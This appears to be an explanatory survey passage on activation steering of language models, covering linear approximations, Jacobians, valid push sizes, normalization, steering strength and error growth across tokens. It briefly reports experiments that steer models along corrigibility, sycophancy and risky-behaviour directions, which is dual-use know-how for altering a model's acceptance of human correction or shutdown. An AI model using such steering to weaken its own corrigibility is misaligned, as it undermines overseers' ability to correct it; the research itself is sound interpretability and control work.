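# When linearized steering of a language model stays valid across multi-token generation

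## How steering acts on a model that writes one token at a time

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, an operator adds a vector to its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text, and the rest of the network works on the altered numbers. Researchers have used such vectors to make text less toxic, change its sentiment and introduce a chosen topic. Many methods choose or justify the vector with a linear approximation, in which, near one particular state of the model, doubling the vector doubles its effect. But the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token moves it away from the state where the approximation holds best.

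Developers who steer a model away from toxic or dishonest text need the effect to last for the whole answer, since harmful text can appear hundreds of tokens in. A lasting effect can also be a hazard. Zhu and Zhu (2026) found in *One Token Can Be Enough* that steering at a single token can shape behaviour well after the steering has stopped.

### One token's path through the model

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, stacks of layers that turn a text into a probability for every possible next token. A small example is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the model Jones (2026) examined most closely in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. It has 24 layers, a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and activations of 896 numbers each. Suppose its input is "The package weighs two", with one token per word.

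The model first looks up a vector of 896 numbers for each of the four tokens. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running activation at that token's position. Each layer then adds to the stream twice:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_1),\dots,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)\big), \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde h_i + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde h_i)\big)$$

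Here $h_i$ is the activation at position $i$ as it enters the layer. Attn is attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. It computes three vectors for each position, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the normalized activation by learned matrices. To update the activation at "two", the layer compares that position's query with the keys of all four positions, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The average never includes later positions, so information flows only from left to right. Several units called heads do this in parallel, and another matrix combines their outputs. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that works on each position separately.

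Norm rescales an activation to a standard size before it enters attention or the MLP. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) points out that this rescales only the copy that enters the branch, not the stream itself. The stream vector can therefore grow long, and the longer it is, the less a steering vector of a given length changes the next layer's normalized input.

After the last layer the model normalizes the activation at the final position and multiplies it by an output matrix. The result is one score $z_y$, called a logit, for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

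$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Near zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher values, it picks less likely tokens more often. The model draws one token, say "kilograms", appends it to the text and runs all 24 layers again to get the next one. A complete continuation is called a rollout. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes generation as a random process whose state is the whole text so far. That state grows with every token, so a rollout never returns to an earlier state, even when the model repeats itself word for word.

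No position depends on later ones, so the keys and values of "The package weighs two" stay the same after the model adds "kilograms". To avoid recomputing them at each step, the model stores them in the key-value cache and computes only the new token's query, key and value. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) shows that the new token needs only a single row of attention weights, so the computation per step grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. If a push was active while the model processed a token, the keys and values that later layers cached for that token still reflect the push after the operator switches the steering off.

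### Making a steering vector

The most common recipe is the difference in means. An operator runs two groups of texts through the unsteered model, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that does not, reads the activation at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i=1}^{N_-} h(x_i^-)$$

During generation, the operator replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + c\,v$. The number $c$ is the strength, and a negative $c$ steers the model away from the behaviour.

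Jones built one such vector from a desired group of eight sentences about consciousness and similar philosophical topics and a second group of eight neutral sentences, such as "The package weighs two kilograms." The activations came from the last token of each sentence, after layer 12. The two groups' average activations were 8.1 apart, about 4% of the typical activation length of 189 at that layer. Jones then rescaled the vector to length 189, so that steering strength is measured as a fraction of a typical activation's length. On that scale, a strength of 0.043 reproduces the natural difference between the groups, and most of the detailed experiments used 1.5 to 1.8 times that strength.

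Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) use a different unit in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They built their vectors from 100 contrastive samples, left them at their natural length, and tested strengths from −5 to 5 on text summaries. A strength of 1 on their scale adds the natural contrast at full length, while on Jones's scale it would add a vector as long as the activation itself, more than twenty times the length of the natural contrast. Strengths from different papers can be compared only after they are converted to the same unit.

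Researchers also add the vector at different token positions. Jones added it at every position, including those in the prompt. Zhu and Zhu added it over a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes only at that token.

### Jacobian and linearization

An operator who wants to predict the effect of a push without trying it out needs a simpler stand-in for the network. Let $f$ be the function that turns an activation at one point of the model into an activation further on. Its Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives, with entries $J_{ij} = \partial f_i/\partial h_j$: entry $ij$ is the rate at which output number $i$ changes when input number $j$ changes. Around a chosen state $\bar h$, the operating point,

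$$f(\bar h + \delta) = f(\bar h) + J(\bar h)\,\delta + r(\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the deviation from the operating point and $r(\delta)$ is the remainder, the part of the true response that the straight-line prediction misses. Linearization means dropping $r$.

A made-up layer with two numbers in place of 896 shows the mechanics. Like a transformer layer, it returns its input plus something nonlinear:

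$$f(h_1,h_2) = \big(h_1 + h_1h_2,\;\; h_2 + \tfrac12 h_1^2\big), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 1+h_2 & h_1 \\ h_1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the operating point $(1, 2)$, the output is $(3,\ 2.5)$ and the Jacobian has rows $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. For a push of $(0.1,\ 0.1)$, the linearization predicts an output change of $(0.4,\ 0.2)$, about 2% short of the true change of $(0.41,\ 0.205)$. For a push ten times as long, $(1, 1)$, it predicts a change of $(4, 2)$, which is 20% short of the true change of $(5,\ 2.5)$. The error grew a hundredfold when the push grew tenfold because the error in linearizing a smooth function starts with squared terms. How large a push a real model allows before this error matters has to be measured.

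The Jacobian also depends on the state. At $(2, 3)$ its rows are $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$. A push of $(0.1,\ 0)$, which changes the output by about $(0.3,\ 0.1)$ at the first state, now changes it by about $(0.4,\ 0.2)$. Using the old matrix here would underestimate the effect on the second number by half, however small the push. A linearization can therefore fail because the push is too large or because the state has changed since the matrix was computed.

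In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the Jacobian of one layer at one position, with all other positions held constant, has 896 × 896 entries, or about 800,000. Because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, this matrix is the identity plus a correction. The identity part passes on any change to the layer's input unchanged. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), this property makes steering possible, because whatever an operator adds at one layer reaches every later layer.

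### Through the layers and along the text

A push travels in two directions. Within one forward pass (one run through the stack) it moves up through the layers, from the place where the operator adds it to the logits. Across passes it moves along the text, from one token to the next. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, speak of vertical and horizontal propagation. Amo Alonso and Pavone write down a chain of derivatives for each direction:

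$$J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_{\ell+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_K\,G_{K-1}\cdots G_{k+1}$$

In the first chain, each $J$ is the Jacobian of one layer, and the product measures how a small change after layer $\ell$ alters the activation after the last layer, $L$. In the second, each $G$ is the derivative of the generated sequence with respect to the same sequence one token earlier, and the product covers the steps from token $k$ to the last token, $K$.

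The first chain poses no problem in a standard transformer, since its layers are smooth functions. The second breaks when the model draws a token. A token is one item from a list, so a small push either leaves the choice unchanged or swaps it for a different token, and Amo Alonso and Pavone note that no gradient passes through that step. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that a rollout given a small disturbance picked the same tokens as the undisturbed one for a while, and the distance between their activations could even shrink. Once the two runs chose different tokens, the distance quickly grew.

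A linear model across tokens is still possible if one changes the generation process or assumes linearity. Jones fed back the probability-weighted average of all token vectors instead of a sampled token, which makes the loop smooth and gives it an exact derivative, but adds that ordinary generation with a growing context is a different system. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary sampling and assumes that how well one token's activation matches the target behaviour depends linearly on the match at the previous token and on whether steering was on at that token. This rule is an assumption about the model's average response, not derived from the model's Jacobians.

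So a result about how steering acts across layers does not establish how it acts across tokens, or vice versa. If every layer is close to linear around some operating point, an operator can predict how a push at layer 12 shifts the probabilities of the next token, but not necessarily which text follows fifty tokens later or whether the same Jacobians still apply there. Conversely, a steering effect could fade smoothly along the text in a model whose single layers are far from linear. Farid went through about 200 papers on language models as dynamical systems and found local linear descriptions of single layers, measured in trained models, but no study of linearization for generation.

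Published controllers differ in whether they account for token-by-token generation. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, planned their interventions across layers and left the token loop out of the plan for simplicity. For symbolic music, *Closing the Loop* (2026) adapted a layer-to-layer controller to run from one generation step to the next.

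### Three ways to compute the push

Every scheme below adds a correction $u_t$ to the activation $h_t$ while the model processes token $t$. The schemes differ in how much of the model's current state they use to compute $u_t$.

A fixed steering vector ignores that state:

$$u_t = c\,v$$

The vector and its strength are the same at every steered token, but their effect can vary. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect depends on the activation to which the vector is added and on the computation that follows. The vector may come from a difference in means or from a linearization. For the latter, *First-Order Steering* (2026) averages Jacobians over a dataset and takes its vectors from the columns of the average.

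Fixed-model feedback measures the activation and corrects it by as much as the reading calls for:

$$u_t = (s^* - v^\top h_t)\,K\,v$$

With $v$ scaled to length one, $v^\top h_t$ is the projection of the activation onto the feature direction, which measures how much of the feature is present. The setpoint $s^*$ is the controller's target for this projection, and the gain $K$, a number or a matrix, converts the error into a correction. If the setpoint is 5, the projection 3 and the gain 0.5, the controller adds $1 \cdot v$. Once the projection reaches 5, it adds nothing. Skifstad and colleagues derive their gains from Jacobians that they compute once and reuse at every token, so the gains stay fixed while the correction changes with the current activation. Eshraghi and colleagues also fix their gains in advance, but they use the error to set the probability that a token receives a push of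 constant size.

Relinearized control computes the derivatives again as the state changes. Zhang (2026), in *AROMA*, uses a rule of this kind to make a model that reads images give a chosen answer to a counting question:

$$u_t = -\min\!\left(\frac{m(h_t)}{\|q_t\|},\,\rho\right)\frac{q_t}{\|q_t\|}, \qquad q_t = \nabla m(h_t)$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the strongest rival answer leads the chosen one, $q_t$ is its gradient at the current state, and $\rho$ caps the length of a step. If the margin were exactly linear, one uncapped step would close it. Because it is not, Zhang takes a short step, runs the model again, recomputes the margin and the gradient, and repeats this up to 20 times. The procedure reached 81% of the correct answers it aimed for, compared with 15% when the direction stayed fixed and the steps were the same length. But all of those steps fall within a single prediction.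 Controlling multi-token generation this way would require computing at least one new gradient whenever the controller updates its linear model, possibly at every token.

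## What it means for a linear approximation to be valid, and how large a push it allows

Researchers who say a linear approximation works for steering may mean any of three things. Activation validity means the linearization correctly predicts how a push changes downstream activations, up to and including the logits. Probability validity means it correctly predicts the change in next-token probabilities. Behavioural success means the finished text shows the intended behaviour. A result for one claim does not carry over to another, because the softmax function converts logits into probabilities and repeated sampling from those probabilities produces the text.

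### Activations, probabilities and finished text

The softmax alone can break probability validity. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model whose logits are exactly linear in the strength of the push. Each context has its own activation $h$, a matrix $W$ turns it directly into logits, and steering with a difference-in-means vector gives the logits $W(h + c\,v)$. The vocabulary consists of groups of tokens, one group per concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own group. If the model has learned the frequencies in its training data perfectly, the steered probability of token $y$ and its rate of change are

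$$p_c(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{c\,M(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,e^{c\,M(y')}}, \qquad \frac{d p_c(y)}{dc} = p_c(y)\,\big(M(y) - \bar M_c\big)$$

The log-odds $M(y)$ measure how strongly token $y$ is associated with the target concept. They equal the token's average log-probability after contexts that express the concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting contexts. $\bar M_c$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. This average grows with steering strength, because steering moves probability to tokens with high log-odds. A token's probability therefore rises while its log-odds exceed the average and falls once the average exceeds them. Only the tokens with the highest log-odds keep becoming more likely.

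In an example with three tokens, the probabilities before steering are 90%, 9% and 1%, and each unit of steering strength adds 0, 1 and 2 to the respective logits. A linear approximation of the logits is therefore exact at every strength. For the middle token's probability, the linear approximation at zero strength predicts a gain of 8 percentage points per unit. At a strength of 1 it predicts 17%, and the true value is 20%. The true probability peaks at 32%, at a strength of 2.25. By a strength of 5 it has fallen to 6%, while the approximation predicts 49%.

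Probability validity can also hold when the generated text shows no visible change. Suppose a push raises the probability of a cheerful word from 0.01% to 0.1%, exactly as predicted. The word would still appear at that position in only about one completion in a thousand. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that such changes don't show in sampled text until the target concept's words become fairly likely.

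Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found a case in which two steering vectors had nearly the same measured effects at the first token but produced very different text. They built difference-in-means vectors for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then subtracted each vector's component along the 15 directions in which the first-token prediction curved most sharply. This component made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, and removing it barely changed the first-token measurements. But in completions of 80 to 150 tokens, Mistral-7B's positive-sentiment score rose from 0.67 with the original vector to 0.97 with the trimmed one.

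Steering can produce the desired behaviour even when the linearization is inaccurate. An operator can try ten strengths and keep the one that gives the best text, without predicting the effect of any of them. The vector then has a useful direction, but a linear prediction of its effect at that strength may still be far off.

### How a model encodes a concept is a separate question

Many papers justify steering vectors with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. This hypothesis concerns where a concept lies among a layer's activations, while activation validity concerns how the later layers respond to a push. A researcher can test part of the hypothesis without pushing the model, by checking whether a linear classifier can separate activations from texts with and without the concept. A model could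 encode politeness along a straight line and still respond to pushes along that line in a sharply curved way. It could also encode the days of the week in a circle while its later layers respond almost linearly to small pushes. Azizi and colleagues similarly point out that a linear classifier may be able to read a concept from the activations, but how well steering with it works depends on the curvature of the response.

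In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied the encoding side by testing Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour or personality trait. For each dataset, Braun built a difference-in-means vector at layer 13 from 250 training questions, each paired with an answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Braun then measured how the vector changed the gap between the two answers' logits on 500 new questions. The vectors worked on average, but they moved the gap the wrong way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

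Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. One was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences that went into it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The other was separability, which Braun measured by projecting both groups of activations onto the steering direction and dividing the distance between their averages by their spread:

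$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}_+ - \text{mean}_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\text{var}_+ + \text{var}_-)}}$$

When the individual differences point in many directions, they cancel in the average. In the least steerable datasets, a typical individual difference was more than four times as long as the resulting vector, compared with about twice as long in the most steerable ones. Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but these vectors steered about equally well and tended to do poorly on the same datasets. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents some behaviours. In a short paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) note that the experiments were limited to one model, multiple-choice questions and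 one steering method. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that a vector's reliability depends on how strongly the two groups of activations are separated.

In Braun's work, "linear approximation" means approximating a behaviour by one direction. The results do not show how curved the model's response is. Suppose a push raises the logit gap for one prompt and lowers it for another, each in exact proportion to the strength. A linearization at each prompt would be exact, but the vector would still fail on one of them because their Jacobians differ. Braun's overall score for each dataset also assumes a straight line, since it is the slope of the line that best fits the average logit gap at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Braun took this measure from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*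 (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024).

### The remainder bound and the valid range

For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem limits how wrong a linearization can be. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, use it to keep robots within safe limits. Each component of the remainder has the form on the left, and the bound on the right follows from it:

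$$r_i(\delta) = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_i(\xi)\,\delta, \qquad \|r(\delta)\| \le \frac{L}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

$H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the $i$-th output, and $\xi$ is some point on the line segment between the operating point and the pushed state. The curvature constant $L$ is the maximum rate at which the Jacobian changes with distance anywhere on that segment.

The valid range follows from the tolerance. An operator who accepts an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the output needs $\frac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2 \le \varepsilon$. An operator who accepts an error of at most a share $\tau$ of the predicted change needs $\frac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2 \le \tau\, g\,\|\delta\|$, where $g = \|J\delta\|/\|\delta\|$ is the size of the linear response per unit of push in the chosen direction. Solving for the length of the push gives

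$$\|\delta\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{L}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\delta\| \le \frac{2\,\tau\,g}{L}$$

The made-up two-dimensional layer $f(h_1,h_2) = (h_1+h_1h_2,\ h_2+\tfrac12h_1^2)$ has a curvature constant of about 1.15. With a tolerance of 0.01, its valid range is 0.13. The push $(0.1,\ 0.1)$ has length 0.14, slightly beyond this range, and its error of 0.011 slightly exceeds the tolerance. With a relative tolerance of 5%, the range depends on the direction of the push. At the operating point $(1, 2)$, a push along $(1, 1)$ produces a linear response 3.2 times its own length, so the range in that direction is 0.27.

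With the relative tolerance, if two directions have the same curvature, the one the model responds to more strongly has the longer range. In a language model, their curvatures probably differ. The constant $L$ also has to cover the whole region the push might reach. A value that covers every possible state is safe, but usually so large that the range is uselessly short. Fang and colleagues therefore bound the curvature only near the trajectory a robot plans to follow. They handled systems with up to 168 state variables and reached rates of up to 67 control updates a second.

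One layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 720 million second derivatives at a single position. Azizi and colleagues kept the problem manageable by studying a single output, the negative log-probability of a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They averaged it over 12 prompts and estimated the most and least curved directions from gradients at slightly shifted steering vectors. For sentiment and sycophancy, the ratio of the highest to the lowest curvature ranged from 50 to 3,727, depending on the model and layer. A single limit on how far one can steer therefore means little without a direction. Under an absolute tolerance, the valid range is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature, so it would be 7 to 61 times as long in the flattest direction as in the sharpest.

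Their measurement concerns probability validity more than activation validity. They split the curvature at strength $c$ into two parts:

$$H = c^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,J^\top S\,J \;+\; \sum_j \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}\,\nabla^2 z_j\Big], \qquad S = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative log-probability and $J$ is the Jacobian from the steered activation to the logits $z_j$. The first part comes from the softmax and would remain even if every layer after the push were exactly linear. The second comes from the curvature of those layers. According to Azizi and colleagues, the first part usually dominates, so the logits can respond almost linearly even when this measure of curvature is high. The curvature estimates and the bounds derived from them apply at a strength of 1 and don't cover the text experiments at higher strengths.

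### Normalization as a worked case

The normalization step is simple enough to solve exactly. Leaving out its learned scaling factors, it divides an activation by its length: $N(h) = h/\|h\|$. Let the push $\delta$ be at right angles to the activation, and let $r = \|\delta\|/\|h\|$ be its relative size. By Pythagoras' theorem, the pushed activation is $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ times as long as the original. After normalization, the component along the push is

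$$\text{predicted: } r, \qquad \text{true: } \frac{r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

The linearization overestimates the true value because it holds the activation's length constant. The relative error is $\sqrt{1+r^2}-1$.

| Relative size of the push | Predicted change | True change | Overprediction | Shrinkage of the original activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.0995 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.330 | 6% | 6% |
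| 1 | 1.000 | 0.707 | 41% | 29% |

The last column shows a side effect of the push. The normalized activation always has length one, so adding the push shrinks what was there before. A push as long as the activation itself weakens everything else that the activation encodes by 29%, whereas the linearization predicts no weakening. The two effects together give a remainder of length $\sqrt{1+r^2}-1$, which never exceeds $r^2/2$, in line with the remainder bound.

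Jones's detailed experiments used pushes of about 0.065 to 0.077 times the typical activation length. If such a push is at right angles to the activation, the linear approximation overpredicts its effect after one normalization step by at most 0.3%. Tolerating a 5% error would allow pushes of up to 0.32 times the activation length. The approximation may well have a shorter valid range in a complete model, because attention and the MLP add their own curvature and a push passes through many layers. How the errors develop over many tokens depends on whether nearby trajectories converge or diverge.

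Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied adding a steering vector at every position in a transformer with normalization. They proved that as the steering strength increases indefinitely, the logits approach those of the normalized steering vector alone, which do not depend on the prompt. By contrast, a linearization predicts logits that grow without limit.

Normalization also shows why a matrix can match a model's output exactly and still predict changes badly. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a "detached" Jacobian, which treats state-dependent factors such as attention weights and normalization lengths as constants. Multiplied by the input, this matrix reproduces the model's output almost perfectly. For the normalization step alone, the detached matrix is the identity divided by $\|h\|$, and it turns $h$ into exactly the right output. If $h$ becomes 10% longer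 without changing direction, the detached matrix predicts that the output also grows by 10%, but the true output does not change, as the ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts. The detached matrix can still steer the model without predicting changes accurately. Computed once for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applied to the input "Here is a painting of the", it made the model write about the bridge.

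### What happens as the strength increases

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived how two broader quantities depend on strength in their simplified model. One is the average probability of the target concept's tokens, which follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at low strengths, rises steeply in the middle and levels off at high strengths. A linearization at zero strength uses the slope of this curve at the point where the unsteered model lies. If the unsteered model is on the flat part at the bottom, the linearization will underestimate the effect of a moderate push and overestimate the effect of a large one.

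The other quantity is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. It measures the general quality of the predictions, and lower is better. For small strengths, it changes by

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(c) = \tfrac12\,c^2 \sum_x \pi_x\,\mathrm{Var}_x(M) + o(c^2)$$

where $\pi_x$ is the frequency of context $x$ and $\mathrm{Var}_x(M)$ is the variance of the log-odds over the tokens that may follow it. There is no term proportional to $c$, because the perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy and any small move away from a minimum starts out flat. A linearization at zero strength therefore predicts that steering does no damage at all. In this model the entire loss of quality is part of the remainder, so an operator who relies on a linear prediction of the benefits still needs a separate measurement of the harm.

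Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested 11 language models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters, with 12 concepts such as joy, depression and mathematics. They built each steering vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 contrasting texts, and added it at every position of the prompt. As the strength grew, most of the tokens related to a concept became more likely and then less likely, while a few kept becoming more likely. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction and levelled off at extreme strengths.

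Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the S-shaped curve by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and asking another language model whether the concept was present. The results mostly followed the predicted shape. In some exceptions, a punctuation mark became the most likely token, and the text degenerated before it showed the concept. The strength at which a token's probability peaks also depends on the context, so a strength that suits one prompt can be excessive for another. They suggest first finding the strength at which the text visibly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that makes the concept most present while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

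### Steering vectors from a Jacobian

The linearization can also choose the direction of the push. *Power Steering* (Ayyub, 2026) takes the Jacobian $J$ from one layer to a later one and looks for the directions with the largest linear response:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \|J v\|$$

The solution is $v_1$, the right singular vector of $J$ with the largest singular value. The next singular vectors solve the same problem among directions at right angles to the earlier ones. Ayyub computes them by power iteration, which starts from a random vector $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with $J^\top J v$, rescaled to length one. Each round amplifies the component along $v_1$ more than any other. Automatic differentiation computes the products with $J$ and $J^\top$ without building the whole matrix. Finding a dozen vectors for one pair of layers takes about as much computation as 15 forward passes.

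The natural comparison is MELBO, an earlier method that searches for the push of a fixed length $R$ with the largest true effect on the later layer:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|=R} \|f(h+\delta) - f(h)\|$$

MELBO needs a slower, nonlinear optimization. For very small pushes, it has the same solution as the linear problem, because $f(h+\delta) - f(h)$ is almost equal to $J\delta$. For larger pushes, MELBO can use curvature that the Jacobian misses. If the Jacobian's vectors steer as well as MELBO's, the linear approximation is as useful as the nonlinear search for finding a direction, whether or not it predicts the size of the effect.

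Ayyub compared the methods on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or shutdown by humans, in Qwen3-14B. The MELBO and Jacobian vectors each came from a single prompt, and the contrastive vector came from 150. On 60 questions from each of two datasets, the share of corrigible answers changed roughly in proportion to steering strength, and the MELBO and Jacobian vectors performed about equally well. This proportional change is weak evidence that the model responds linearly in general, because Ayyub selected the vectors partly for how evenly their effect grew with strength. At high strengths, the MELBO and Jacobian vectors increased the number of answers that chose neither option, but the contrastive vector did not.

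In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand extended the comparison to seven evaluations of risky behaviour in the same model. The Jacobian vectors scored almost as well as MELBO on first-token logits, but MELBO did slightly better when a language model judged sampled text. Both methods steered more strongly than contrastive vectors. The linear approximation lost little at the first token and somewhat more in the sampled text, but we cannot tell from this comparison whether curvature caused the gap.

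The largest effect in *Power Steering* was on arithmetic. After a few examples, Qwen3-1.7B-Base tends to guess on questions such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" Adding a singular vector of the Jacobian from layer 7 to layer 25 raised its accuracy on these questions from about 6% to 90%, and the steered model worked out each variable before multiplying. The same vector raised accuracy on three-variable questions from 6% to 85% but lowered it on hard word problems from 79% to 68%. The unsteered model already multiplied two given numbers correctly 97.5% of the time, so the vector seems to have brought out an existing ability. Ayyub found the vector by searching 378 pairs of layers, so the result is good evidence that such a vector exists but much weaker evidence that the first vector an operator tries will work.

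On open-ended prompts, such as requests for code or stories, the vectors mostly changed style and formatting. Ayyub observed the strongest effects where the model was already balanced between two kinds of answer, or where it had an ability it was not using. The size of the linear response also predicted the effect on the output poorly. Lower-ranked singular vectors sometimes changed the next-token probabilities more than the top one, and a large change in probabilities sometimes changed only minor formatting. A vector that worked with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 sometimes lost its effect with greedy decoding.

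Ayyub had to tune the size of the push separately. The first attempt used a fixed norm of 10, but the norm of MLP outputs in Qwen3-8B varies about 50-fold across layers. The same push made the text incoherent when applied at early layers and had little effect at late ones. Scaling the push to 0.35 times the norm of the residual stream gave more consistent results. At that size, a single normalization step can make the linear approximation overpredict the push's effect by 6%.

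### Effective pushes far larger than natural changes

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, asked whether a successful push puts the model into a state that it would also reach on its own. Their first experiment illustrates such a change. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state through a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they changed the internal representation of one written state while leaving the visible text alone. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time in the two versions of the task, compared with about 2% after edits of equal dimension elsewhere in the activation. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, which shows that the edit had replaced a value the model went on to use.

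Shih and colleagues tested ordinary steering with Function Vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples with shuffled answers, which made the task hard to infer, and the vector was meant to restore the correct behaviour. The natural change, used for comparison, is the difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts at the same layer and position.

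At the strengths that worked best, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shih and colleagues scored the effects on a scale where 1 is the gain from inserting the correct prompt's activations at the final position of every later layer. The full-size vectors scored 0.54 in Qwen and 0.82 in Llama. Shrunk to the size of the natural change, they scored 0.007 and 0.017. Inserting the natural activation at a single layer also had almost no effect. A successful push therefore did not recreate the state that the model naturally reaches at that layer.

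The small pushes failed, but results at only the small and full strengths cannot show whether the response is linear. If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, the small push in Qwen would predict a score of about 0.56 at full size, close to the measured 0.54. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.43, about half the measured 0.82. But the error ranges of the small effects include zero and, when scaled to full size, also include the measured scores in both models.

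Shih and colleagues also tested the local explanation more directly. They measured the vector's first-order effect, which is the change in the log-probability gap between the correct answer and a wrong one, as predicted by the derivative at the unsteered state. They then removed the component of the vector responsible for this effect. If local sensitivity explained the steering, the steering should have stopped working, but the score stayed at 0.54 in Qwen and fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 in Llama. A control vector with the same length and first-order effect as the original, but at nearly right angles to it, scored only 0.10 and −0.14. Adding the original vector only after the last layer also did almost nothing, so the push seems to work through the layers in between.

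Shih and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive because rounding to a 16-bit number format left the vectors' lengths mismatched by about one part in ten thousand, ten times their preset tolerance. But a mismatch that small is unlikely to account for such large differences in effect. So the results are some evidence that a derivative at the unsteered state does not explain the effects of pushes this large, at least for one task in each of two models.

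## How a small error grows or shrinks over many steps

A linearization that is accurate for one step may be far off after fifty, or it may stay accurate for as long as the system runs. This depends on how much error each step adds and whether later steps shrink or magnify it. Dynamical systems theory studies this question for any process that repeatedly applies a rule to its own output. Its results come from mathematics and control engineering, and each holds only under conditions that a language model may or may not meet.

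### The error recursion

Suppose a system moves from state $x_t$ to $x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + u_t$, where $u_t$ is a push. A step can be one layer or one token. The operating point is now a whole path $\bar x_0, \bar x_1, \dots$, the one the system follows without pushes. Subtracting this path from the pushed one and linearizing $f$ at each $\bar x_t$ gives a rule for the deviation $e_t = x_t - \bar x_t$:

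$$e_{t+1} = J_t\,e_t + u_t + r_t, \qquad \|r_t\| \le \frac{L}{2}\|e_t\|^2$$

Here $J_t$ is the Jacobian at $\bar x_t$, $r_t$ is the remainder of that step and $L$ is the curvature constant. Applying the rule $T$ times gives

$$e_T = J_{T-1}\cdots J_0\,e_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1}\,(u_t + r_t)$$

The linear prediction is the same expression without the $r_t$. Its error is therefore the sum of all the remainders, each multiplied by the Jacobians of the steps that follow it. The error comes mostly from recent remainders if those Jacobians shrink vectors, and mostly from the oldest ones if they stretch vectors.

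A controller that uses $J_0$ at every step makes a further error of $(J_t - J_0)\,e_t$, which is proportional to the deviation $e_t$, not to its square.

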